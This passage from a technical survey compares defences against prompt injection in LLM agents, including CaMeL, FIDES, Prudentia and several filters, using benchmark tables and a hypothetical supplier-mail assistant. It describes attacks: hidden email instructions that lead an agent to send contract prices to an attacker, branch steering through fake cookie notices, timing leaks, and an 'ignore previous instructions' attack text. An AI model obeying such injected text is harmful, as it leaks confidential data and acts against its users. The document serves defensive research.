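Only the employee may read the reply, because nobody else has access to both the email and the files. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that takes the tool's name, the inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the policy for sending email requires that every recipient be allowed to read the body, the interpreter blocks the last line of the program, and the prices stay inside the company even though the reader followed the attacker's instructions twice.

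The same policy would stop the assistant from sending a genuine supplier a price list that the supplier is entitled to see. Somebody would have to add the supplier to the list of permitted readers, or the employee would have to approve the message. CaMeL's guarantees depend on how good its policies are, and a looser policy that allowed any message to a known supplier would let that supplier steal the prices.

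### Gaps in the tags

Tags can miss an attack that only affects which branch of a program runs. Suppose an employee types, "If they accept our terms, confirm the order." The program uses the reader to check whether the sender accepts, and sends a confirmation if the reader returns yes. An injection can make the reader return yes even when the email rejects the terms. The planner wrote the confirmation, so its text is tagged as trusted, and a policy that checks only that tag allows the message.

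*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds, in a formal model of dual-model agents, that tags which follow the data but not the control flow aren't enough for every plan. A stricter interpreter can also treat everything inside the branch as depending on the email. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, recommend such a strict mode for loops whose length depends on a secret. The interpreter then blocks tool calls that change anything, or asks the user to confirm them. In the mail assistant, a similar rule would stop the false confirmation, but an employee would also have to approve every true one.

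Foerster and colleagues demonstrated a related attack, which they call branch steering, on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A plan for such an agent usually includes a branch for closing cookie notices. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website. The planner wrote that branch in advance, so the click doesn't violate control flow integrity.

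Policies are little help here because a click at a given point on the screen can do anything from closing a window to deleting data. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against branch steering in these agents to be probabilistic. The mail assistant is easier to protect because its tools have clear meanings, so a policy can check who will receive an email and what it contains.

Information can also leak without passing through any value that a policy checks. Tallam and Miller describe a loop in which the number of requests to a server equals a secret number, so the server's log reveals the secret. If the mail assistant opened a supplier's web page once for each outstanding order, the supplier could count the orders. Errors and delays can also reveal secrets. An interpreter can combine repeated requests into one or limit the length of loops, but each precaution adds work or restricts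 the programs a planner can write.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If an attacker persuades an employee to paste a malicious instruction into the assistant, the planner will write a program for it. Policies would still apply to that program, so the attacker couldn't simply have the prices sent to an outside address. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests for suspicious links and phrases, which amounts to adding a filter.

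### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, but the result depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks when there was no attack and let no attacks succeed, according to published figures quoted in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's own tests, GPT-4o without a defence completed 83.0% of tasks but carried out the attacker's goal 57.7% of the time.

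Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so these figures come from separate evaluations. CaMeL's completion rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, but the 29-point gap is too large to be explained by chance. *SecureClaw* (2026) later reran CaMeL using an adapted version of the released code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

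If the mail assistant failed to complete an extra 29 of every 100 replies, employees would have to write about 580 more of the 2,000 daily replies themselves. At three minutes each, that is 29 hours of work a day, slightly more than the 25 hours needed to review the alarms from a filter with a 0.5% false positive rate. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because AgentDojo's tasks are more varied than answering mail and GPT-4o is now an old model.

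However, a better model can't recover all the lost tasks. Some fail because the planner writes a faulty program, which a stronger planner does less often, but others fail because a policy forbids them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL, with policies switched on, completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with each of the two models tested. The paper attributes this to restrictions so strict that many tasks are impossible. Its own system, which lets programmers declare specific untrusted values acceptable, completed about twice as many tasks but is somewhat less secure.

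Tallam and Miller also think that CaMeL cannot complete many tasks because it treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They propose three levels of control: a basic check for low-risk reading, a quick confirmation before changes within the user's own files, and the full checks for actions such as sending email. This would help an assistant that mostly sorts and files documents more than one that mostly sends replies, because each reply would still need the full checks.

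### Tokens and delay

CaMeL uses more tokens than an ordinary agent because the planner needs long instructions and the reader needs separate calls. On the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to Debenedetti and colleagues' paper on CaMeL.

Suppose an ordinary reply from the mail assistant takes 10,000 input tokens at $2 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $10 per million. These prices and token counts are invented. The reply costs 3 cents, or 8.4 cents with CaMeL's overhead. At 2,000 replies a day, CaMeL adds about $107 a day or $39,000 a year, close to the $42,000 for checking all incoming mail with the hosted filter. CaMeL's added cost grows with the number of replies, while the filter's fee grows with the amount of incoming mail.

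The company could save money by using a smaller model as the reader, since extracting a date is easier than writing a program. Willison points out that running the reader on the company's own machines could also protect privacy, because the supplier of the planning model would never receive the contents of emails or files.

The extra calls also take time. Tallam and Miller estimate that a reader that takes one to two seconds per call will need more than ten seconds to process ten emails. This estimate relies on old figures for GPT-4 and assumes the calls run one after another. Independent calls can run at the same time, but a step that needs an earlier answer must wait for it.

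Tallam and Miller, who work for the company SentinelAI, suggest three further savings:

- **Reuse plans.** Many employees make the same few requests, so the software can store a program that works and skip the planner next time.
- **Replace the reader with ordinary code** where the data has a fixed format.
- **Batch the reader's work**, for example by extracting the amounts from 100 receipts in a single call.

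They report that the first two together cut token use and delay by up to 50% in internal tests, but they give no details that would let others check this. Batching also weakens security, which they don't discuss. If 100 receipts share one call, an injection in one of them can alter the amounts for the other 99. Map-reduce prevents this by processing each document separately.

### When the next step depends on what the assistant reads

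All these designs have trouble with tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text. Suppose a genuine supplier writes, "Please register on our new portal, then send the confirmation number to our logistics partner," and the employee types, "Do what they ask." The steps are in the email, so the planner can't write a program for them without reading the email. The software can't distinguish the supplier's instructions from an injection.

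Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data. That is plausible for requests such as "summarise this thread" or "tell my regular contacts I'm on holiday". The second request needs a loop, because the number of recipients isn't known in advance, but a program can contain one. The claim is less plausible for an employee who wants the assistant to follow the steps in a supplier's email. The employee would have to read the email and restate the steps, which removes part of the reason for having an assistant.

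The problem is common to most defences of this type. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 works on defences and found that 34 couldn't handle such tasks. One of its examples is an agent that has to follow the instructions in a configuration file, a routine job in software development.

A fixed plan can also fail when the data contains no instructions. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that must fetch last week's sales from a billing system and plot them. If the planned request no longer works, an ordinary agent can read the error message and try another. An agent with a strictly fixed plan may repeat the failed request and never finish. The planner could write alternatives in advance, but it often can't foresee every error.

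Foerster and colleagues measured how much planning this takes for agents that operate a computer. Their planner never receives the screen's contents, so its plan has to cover every notice, missing button and unexpected page that might appear.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

About half of the steps in the computer-use plans were fallbacks that didn't run on a given attempt. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models had without the defence. Foerster and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of several attempts worked, which is generous because a user can't always tell which attempt succeeded. Small open models improved by up to 19%, apparently because the structured planning helped them.

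The planner can also revise its plan without reading the text that caused the failure. In *Kaer* (2026), a system for several cooperating agents, the planner receives only a failure report of a narrow, predefined type. The software accepts the revised plan only if it still satisfies every policy or the user explicitly authorises an exception.

In the mail assistant, the possible reports might be "file not found", "access denied" and "address rejected". An attacker could trigger a false "file not found" and make the planner search elsewhere, but couldn't choose the search terms. These reports let the planner recover from failures such as a renamed folder, but they don't help with the supplier's request to register on the portal, because no short list of failure types can describe a new task.

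### Building and maintaining the system

CaMeL is harder to add to a working agent than a filter is, because the team has to replace the agent's usual loop of reading and acting with a planner, an interpreter and a reader. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite the custom interpreter as an example of a heavy implementation burden. Foerster and colleagues say that making their version useful took as much engineering as building earlier computer-use agents. Plan-then-execute agents are a simpler starting point, and *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) is a guide to them.

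Only partly separating planning from untrusted text may not be enough. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues attacked IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each third-party app in isolation. IsolateGPT's planner drafts a detailed plan, but the system keeps only the list of apps. A second model then chooses each app after reading the results of the previous ones, so a malicious app can still influence what happens next.

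ACE first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, with generic steps such as "read file" and "send email". It then matches each step to an installed app and checks the permitted data flows before anything runs. Planning from the request alone also protects against malicious text in an app's description, which an ordinary planner would read. ACE stopped every attack in two standard benchmarks and completed more than 80% of tasks in a test of tool use, though these tasks differ from AgentDojo's.

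The tools also need better documentation. An ordinary agent can call a tool and then read the result, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code that processes the result before the tool has run, so it needs the exact output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks omitted these formats, and that CaMeL needed them to achieve reasonable utility. The paper describes adding them as a modest, one-time job. That is fair for the mail assistant's few tools, though someone will have to update the descriptions whenever a supplier changes a tool's output.

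Policies need more continuous attention. Users have to write and maintain them, a limitation that Willison quotes from the CaMeL paper. He says that relying on end users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, and recommend a central library of reusable ones. The mail assistant needs few policies, but it needs accurate records of who may read each file, because CaMeL will make bad decisions if the company's file permissions are wrong.

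When an ordinary agent gets an unexpected result, it often works around the problem unnoticed. A planner that can't read the result can't do this, so developers have to debug more of these problems themselves, working out whether the program, the reader's answer or a tag was wrong. But they have a written program to inspect, and they can test it before it touches any data. CaMeLoT automates part of this by checking programs, before they run, against rules about the order of events. For example, a rule could require the assistant to always report back to the employee after sending an email.

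Reusing plans would reduce several of these drawbacks for the mail assistant. Developers could write and test programs for the most common requests, and the planner would only choose one and fill in details from the employee's request. An employee with an unusual request could still get a draft from a reader model that has no tools and send it themselves.

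## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

CaMeL's tags protect the data, but a team that adopts CaMeL has to replace the usual agent, in which a model reads a result and then chooses the next step. Information-flow control can also work with the usual agent. Every piece of data carries labels for how far to trust it and who may read it. Software copies the labels to anything derived from that data and checks them before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built such a system, FIDES, at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Its planning model may read untrusted text if it needs to, but after that the software allows the model to do less.

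### Two labels and a combining rule

The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be as simple as public or secret, but FIDES can also use a set of people who may read the item. When a model or tool derives something from two items, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind:

$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (t_1 \sqcup t_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

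Here $t_1 \sqcup t_2$ is U if either item is untrusted, and $R_1 \cap R_2$ is the set of people who may read both. With only two confidentiality levels, the result is secret if either item is secret.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used, so FIDES gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything in its input. Before a tool runs, the software can apply two checks:

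- **Trusted action:** the tool call, including its inputs, must have the label T.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it. If $C$ is the set of recipients and $R$ the set of permitted readers, then $C \subseteq R$.

Suppose a purchasing employee tells the mail assistant to answer the fake supplier's email, and the main model reads the email directly.

| Event | Label of the new item | Label of the session afterwards |
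|---|---|---|
| The employee types the request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| The model reads the email | Untrusted; employee and attacker | Untrusted; employee and attacker |
| The model obeys the hidden sentence and fetches the price list | Untrusted; employee | Untrusted; employee |
| The model tries to email the prices to the attacker | None, because the software blocks the call | Untrusted; employee |

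The search runs because it changes nothing and sends nothing outside the company. The price list was trusted and open to the whole purchasing department, but it gets a stricter label because an untrusted session requested it. The final call fails both checks.

Other attacks fail only one of the two checks. If the hidden sentence is an instruction to accept a price increase, the assistant's reply passes the permitted-flow check because the attacker is allowed to read everything in it. The trusted-action check would stop that reply, but it would also stop every legitimate reply from a session that contains outside mail. In their tests, Costa and colleagues therefore allowed an email to be sent if it passed either check, with extra restrictions on untrusted links. That policy would protect the contract prices but let the false acceptance through.

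The labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to know the figures, has emailed to ask about them. Neither email contains a prompt injection for a filter to detect. But once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't answer Marco without approval.

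### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of tool calls, secret data cannot change the content an unauthorised observer receives. As with CaMeL, the observer might still learn something from the timing of the calls or from which calls the agent makes. Hiding which calls the agent makes would require forbidding almost every outgoing call after it reads a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

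The trusted-action check protects integrity by preventing untrusted text from influencing a consequential tool call, but it doesn't stop the agent from telling the user something false. One AgentDojo attack makes the agent tell the user that a place is gorgeous and worth a visit. Costa and colleagues don't count this as a successful injection, because it neither changes the agent's actions nor leaks data. A similar attack on the mail assistant would produce a false summary, which could still cost the company money. The summary keeps its untrusted label, so the product could at least display a warning beside it.

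All of this assumes the labels and policies are correct, and that the user, system prompt, tool descriptions and tool software are trustworthy. FIDES's designers counted no successful AgentDojo attacks against it with the checks on, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. The benchmark's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but it sometimes counted a tool call as a success even though the software had blocked it.

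However, the labels in that test were unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The mail assistant's developers have no list of the fields that attacks will use. If they label the whole internal file store as trusted, an injection in a supplier's PDF that somebody saved there will pass the trusted-action check. Microsoft makes a similar simplification for the code-hosting service GitHub by labeling files and issues from private repositories as trusted. An employee who pastes a customer's message into a private issue could give an injection a trusted label.

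Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a filter has checked it, but they warn against diluting the guarantee this way. An attacker who gets past the filter would also get past the integrity check.

### How one email restricts a whole session

Because the rule always chooses the stricter label, a session's permissions can only stay the same or shrink. *APPA* (2026) calls this collapse. If the session starts with readers $R_0$ and the $i$th item has readers $A_i$, then after $n$ items the permitted readers are

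$$R_n = R_0 \cap A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

Suppose an employee uses one session to answer emails from two genuine suppliers. The employee and supplier A may read the first email, and the employee and supplier B may read the second. Once the assistant has opened both, only the employee may read what it writes, so the permitted-flow check blocks a reply to either supplier. Starting a new session for each email solves this problem, but doesn't help with a task that needs information from both.

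*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a simulator to test how much a better design can help. The number of components and the way tools were divided among agents substantially affected how labels spread, but design alone could not fully prevent the loss of function. Some systems therefore need a way to relax labels. *APPA* allows this through registered conversions, but a conversion that returns too permissive a label can let a forbidden call through.

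When over-tainting blocks a legitimate call, the agent either fails the task or asks a human. Costa and colleagues measured these failures on AgentDojo with no attacks present. The first three columns show results for GPT-4o, and the last shows results for o1, an early reasoning model.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | FIDES with checks, o1 |
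|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

Adding checks to the ordinary agent halved its completion rate in the office workspace and reduced it more in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, after which the software blocks it from making a payment. Travel was unaffected because many of its tools are allowed to run in an untrusted session as long as they leak nothing.

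FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by hiding data in variables, as the dual-model design does. But it hides a field only if reading it would make the session's label stricter. With suitably detailed labels, the planner could read an email's date and verified sender while the subject and body remained hidden. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can also open a hidden variable, though doing so restricts what it can do afterward, so it isn't limited to steps planned in advance.

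How often the planner has to open a variable depends on the task. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of the office tasks as requiring the planner to learn something from the data before choosing its actions, compared with more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. Replying to suppliers is probably closer to the office tasks, unless employees often type requests such as "Do what they ask."

For some of these tasks, a yes-or-no answer from a second model without tools is enough. FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, and a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no because it carries only one bit. The mail assistant's planner could receive a yes or no on whether an email asks for a meeting without reading the attacker's wording, though the attacker could still force a false yes. The version in the table didn't enforce restricted answers, because Costa and colleagues found them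 unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

### The version in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026, Microsoft released an experimental Python version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES on an agent that sorts bug reports.

A developer first labels the data each source returns by integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public, private or user identity, the most sensitive level). For each tool that takes actions, the developer declares whether it accepts untrusted content and the highest confidentiality level it may handle. The developer also lists tools that may run even in an untrusted session, such as one that reads the next email.

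By default, the software stores untrusted results in hidden variables, and a second model without tools processes them. This adds model calls and leaves the main agent to work from summaries. Developers can turn off hiding so that the main model reads the original text, which makes the agent easier to debug. The checks before tool calls still apply when hiding is off.

If a call breaks a policy, the software normally blocks it and returns an error. With a setting called approval on violation, a human instead sees the tool's name and the label that caused the problem, and decides whether to allow the call. Microsoft's documentation also describes a dry-run mode, which tracks labels but blocks nothing. The mail assistant's developers could use it to count the legitimate replies their policies would block.

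That number could be high, because the framework's three confidentiality levels are less precise than sets of readers. If internal files are private and the email tool accepts only public data, the contract prices are safe. But the software would also block the 600 daily replies that need a file, including those to genuine suppliers entitled to the information. If it asked for approval instead of blocking violations, employees would get 600 prompts a day. The setting for untrusted content is also coarse because it applies to a whole tool, whereas Costa and colleagues' policies can require a trusted recipient and still allow an untrusted message body.

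Microsoft acknowledges in its May post that a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. The documentation instead gives the default for tool results as untrusted and public, so a team should test the version it has installed. Both defaults are dangerous for the mail assistant's file search, because an unlabelled price list would count as public and pass the confidentiality check.

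Once an untrusted item enters the main model's input, the rest of the run is untrusted unless somebody explicitly removes the item. Microsoft is considering separate labels for individual messages and labels that weaken over time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that deciding which pieces of data should have their own labels is an open problem, since a model can combine information from anywhere in its input. One of its suggestions is to estimate how much information an output carries about each source. That might reduce over-tainting, but an estimate can't support as firm a guarantee.

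Approvals are also coarse, because the software asks the user about the one call that broke a policy without showing the full history of labels behind it.

Labelling takes work for every tool. Microsoft has released a gateway for connecting existing tools that don't supply labels, but for each one a developer has to specify the output format, write a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy.

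### Counting human approvals as well as completed tasks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by many of the same researchers, argues that completion rates undervalue deterministic defences. It cites a loss of up to 30% of completed tasks on AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues' GPT-4o results show a gap of that size, with completion falling from about 82% for the unprotected agent to 52% for FIDES when weighted by the number of tasks in each environment.

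According to the paper, this comparison is uneven because the defended agent has to work without human help, while the undefended agent's score effectively allows unlimited human approvals. Many products require approval before every consequential action, but an agent with information-flow control needs it only when a call fails a policy check. It can therefore save people time even if it completes no more tasks.

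The paper proposes two measures. The human load is the number of approvals needed across all the tasks that an agent completes successfully. The other is the share of tasks that it completes with at most $k$ approvals each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

TCR stands for task completion rate, and TCR@0 is the share of tasks completed with no human help. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a human would grant it, so no people took part in the test. Every consequential call by the ordinary agent needed approval.

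Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies. The planner must give a reason for opening a variable, and it can prompt the user to endorse the contents as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks an injection in the email, the software will treat the injection as trusted too.

These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over repeated runs:

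| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals per run of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks alone as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. On these figures, even a company that would let an undefended agent act unsupervised would complete almost as many tasks after switching to Prudentia. The result depends on the model. With the smaller o4-mini, Prudentia completed 59.4% of tasks alone, while the ordinary agent completed 70.1% with unlimited approvals. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 versus 7.8) and completed fewer tasks alone.

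The researchers also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of agents that use websites. No attacks succeeded and the agent needed no approvals, but the only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post. The agent can do both without reading any untrusted text, so these results are little evidence of how it would perform on harder tasks.

The human load measure leaves out approvals on failed tasks, so an agent that gives up on difficult tasks can appear to need less supervision. The paper assumes that people would stop every harmful call, but most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. The time saved by asking less often doesn't depend on that assumption.

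If the mail assistant had to request approval for each of its 2,000 daily replies, review would take 18 hours a day at the 33 seconds per request that Hossain and colleagues measured for their fuller display. If Prudentia cut the requests by the same proportion as in the GPT-5 test, about 280 would remain, and review would take under three hours. The saving could be much smaller if many replies contain information from internal files.

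The extra model calls cost less than the time spent reviewing. With GPT-4o, the only model with estimated prices in the paper, an office task cost 1.04 cents for an ordinary agent with labels, 1.67 cents for FIDES and 3.92 cents for Prudentia. At 2,000 replies a day, Prudentia would add about $58 a day, while 16 hours of reviewing at $40 an hour cost $640. Employees would also wait longer with Prudentia, since the average office task took 5.7 steps instead of 3.0. The researchers say they haven't yet tried to reduce these costs.

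## Filters and architectural defences measured on the same tests

Measurements of stand-alone filters and of CaMeL usually come from different machines, models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which defence adds more overhead. Three 2026 studies tested filters and architectural defences side by side. Each study also introduces its own new defence, which performs well in that study's results.

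### The three test setups

In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ten existing defences on AgentDojo, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the main models. They first removed a few tasks and attacks, including tasks that tell the agent to do whatever a file says. They then used four fixed attack texts, ranging from a simple order to ignore previous instructions to a fake user message that also lists the agent's tools.

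The paper's own defence, AttriGuard, is a filter on actions. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard reruns the same model on the same history, but with the outside text rewritten to weaken any commands. An order to send a report, for instance, becomes a neutral statement that the text contains a request to send one. If the model no longer proposes a similar call, AttriGuard blocks the original one. In the mail assistant, AttriGuard should allow a reply that the employee requested and block a search for contract prices that was requested only in the supplier's email.

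*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also used AgentDojo, but with OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini and one fixed attack text in the main comparison. In this system, the main agent specifies which fields it needs before a tool runs. A temporary worker model then reads the result and returns only a structured object. This resembles the dual-model design, but the main agent reads the returned values, so an injection could still reach it inside a text field.

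*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases. AgentDyn's tasks take more steps than AgentDojo's, and harmless outside text often tells the agent what to do next. The ActGuard defence predicts which tools the agent might need next. It searches for outside text that may have caused an unexpected choice of tool or supplied a tool's inputs. If a second model decides the text is an injection, ActGuard deletes it and the agent chooses again.

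Besides CaMeL, the tables below include three existing architectural defences:

- **IPIGuard** plans the tool calls in advance but lets the agent add calls that only read data.
- **Progent** checks each tool call against a set of permissions.
- **DRIFT** drafts a plan and permissions, then checks any departure from the plan while the agent works.

### Speed and completed tasks on AgentDojo

He and colleagues measured time and tokens under the attack that lists the agent's tools. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

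| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Seconds per task | Main agent's tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 33.2% | 32.9% | 11.5 | 12,700 |
| Prompt Guard | 40.2% | 25.4% | 16.9% | 10.1 | 11,200 |
| ProtectAI | 32.6% | 19.7% | 10.2% | 8.6 | 6,500 |
| PIGuard | 34.8% | 11.0% | 1.8% | 6.7 | 4,500 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 52.8% | 0% | 32.4 | 13,600 |
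| IPIGuard | 73.9% | 59.6% | 4.9% | 102.9 | 56,000 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 42.2% | 0% | 165.5 | 149,300 |

With any of the three classifiers, the agent was at least as fast as with no defence. He and colleagues describe CaMeL and IPIGuard as 10 to 100 times slower than the undefended agent, but most of their measurements fall below that range. CaMeL took 14 times as long with Gemini and 7 times as long with Llama. IPIGuard took 9 times as long with Gemini and 4 times as long with Llama.

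CaMeL's delay is still large. It adds 154 seconds to each of the mail assistant's 2,000 daily replies, which would total about 86 hours a day if employees waited for every reply, though most would presumably do something else in the meantime.

The classifiers' speed is partly misleading, because PIGuard shortened the runs by removing text, which left the model less to read but also prevented it from finishing most tasks. Dividing the average time by the share of tasks completed under attack gives 35 seconds per completed task without a defence, 61 with PIGuard, 61 with AttriGuard and 392 with CaMeL. By this measure, PIGuard is no faster than AttriGuard, and CaMeL is still much slower than both.

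Every run in the timing test also contained an attack, and the undefended agent spent some of its time carrying out the attacker's instructions. Few of the mail assistant's items contain an injection, so it would rarely do this. A classifier would therefore add a little time on clean mail instead of saving any. AttriGuard would probably use about twice as many tokens as the undefended agent, as it did with Llama.

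Architectural defences can preserve more function than filters. Even without an attack, the agent completed slightly more tasks with CaMeL than with the ProtectAI or PIGuard filter, and the gap widened under attack. CaMeL keeps malicious text away from the planner, while a filter that detects the text may also remove data the agent needs.

IPIGuard's high completion rate is harder to interpret because Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time, and IPIGuard's fixed plan prevented many of these interruptions. With Llama and no attack, IPIGuard completed 57.6% of tasks, slightly fewer than the 59.8% the undefended agent completed.

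Wen and colleagues measured the total number of tokens used on AgentDojo. These are their results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| ProtectAI | 40.6% | 24.0% | 6.8% | No extra LLM calls for detection |
| PIGuard | 43.3% | 16.4% | 0.9% | No extra LLM calls for detection |
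| Progent | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% | 2.60 million |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 47.9% | 1.3% | 2.37 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% | 6.09 million |

ProtectAI and PIGuard are small classifiers, so they use processor time instead of LLM tokens. Progent and DRIFT used about three times as many tokens as the undefended agent but completed nearly as many tasks, so they look like a good compromise between a classifier and CaMeL.

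Wen and colleagues also combine protection and function in one score, multiplying the share of tasks the agent completes when not under attack by the share of attacks that fail. The undefended agent scores 44, while CaMeL, which stopped every attack, scores 30. Companies should be wary of this ranking because the score does not account for how often attacks occur or how much damage they do.

### Longer tasks on AgentDyn

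Wang and colleagues obtained very different results on AgentDyn. The table shows completion and attack success with GPT-4o-mini. Token use, in millions, counts each output token as four input tokens.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Seconds per task | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% | 54 | 15.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 45.0% | 19.6% | 35.5% | Not given | Not given |
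| ProtectAI | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 101 | 22.6 |
| PIGuard | 16.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% | 118 | 28.4 |
| Progent | 6.7% | 3.8% | 10.7% | Not given | Not given |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 19.1% | 3.6% | 237 | 19.8 |
| ActGuard | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% | 106 | 19.5 |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 212 | 30.9 |

The paper labels its cost table as a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the table's completion and attack figures match the paper's GPT-4o-mini results, so it is unclear which model produced the times.

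Here, ProtectAI and PIGuard roughly doubled the running time instead of reducing it. The classifiers are too small to explain an extra 47 to 64 seconds per task. More likely, the agent kept trying after the filter removed something it needed, whereas in He and colleagues' test it gave up sooner. Wang and colleagues similarly say that ActGuard saves time by avoiding unnecessary blocking and retries.

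Progent's performance depends heavily on the type of task. In the same study and with the same model, the agent with Progent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo but only 6.7% on AgentDyn. The undefended agent's completion rate fell much less, from 67.0% to 46.7%.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well an agent can plan AgentDyn's tasks in advance. Whole-task plans written at the start scored only 10% for matching the steps GPT-4o-mini went on to take, and zero under attack. Predictions of just the next tool scored 66% without an attack and 61% under attack. A defence that fixes the whole plan in advance will therefore block many legitimate steps in such tasks.

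Most of the mail assistant's work is probably closer to AgentDojo, since answering a question about an invoice takes a few predictable steps. A request like "Do what they ask" is closer to AgentDyn. The company could check a sample of past requests to see how often employees make this kind.

### Why CaMeL does worse in reruns

CaMeL completed 53.6% of AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o in its designers' evaluation. In the reruns, it completed 38% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 37% with Llama 3.3 70B, and 30% with GPT-4o-mini. It completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested.

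Part of the difference comes from using weaker models. CaMeL's planner has to write a working program, and GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model than GPT-4o. Llama has trouble even with single tool calls and sometimes leaves out a closing brace. He and colleagues tested a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to resist injections. It completed 78% of tasks, up from 60%, largely because it formatted its calls correctly. Formatting mistakes probably hurt CaMeL more than an ordinary agent, because one error can stop a whole program.

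When a program fails or the software blocks it, the planner can write another. Allowing more retries should raise the completion rate, but each retry uses more tokens. Wang and colleagues give repeated repairs as a reason for CaMeL's high cost.

Some of the difference may come from how each team set up CaMeL, which needs an exact output format and suitable policies for every tool. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn may mean that fixed programs can't handle the benchmark's tasks, but a missing output format or policy could also cause it.

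The figures for extra token use differ partly because the studies calculate them differently. The CaMeL paper reports the median task, which uses a little under three times the usual number of tokens. Wen and colleagues compare total token use and get 7.4 times. A few tasks with very high token use can account for such a gap. For example, if ten tasks normally use the same number of tokens, and a defence makes nine of them use three times as many and the tenth 40 times as many, the median increase is 3 times but the total increases 6.7 times.

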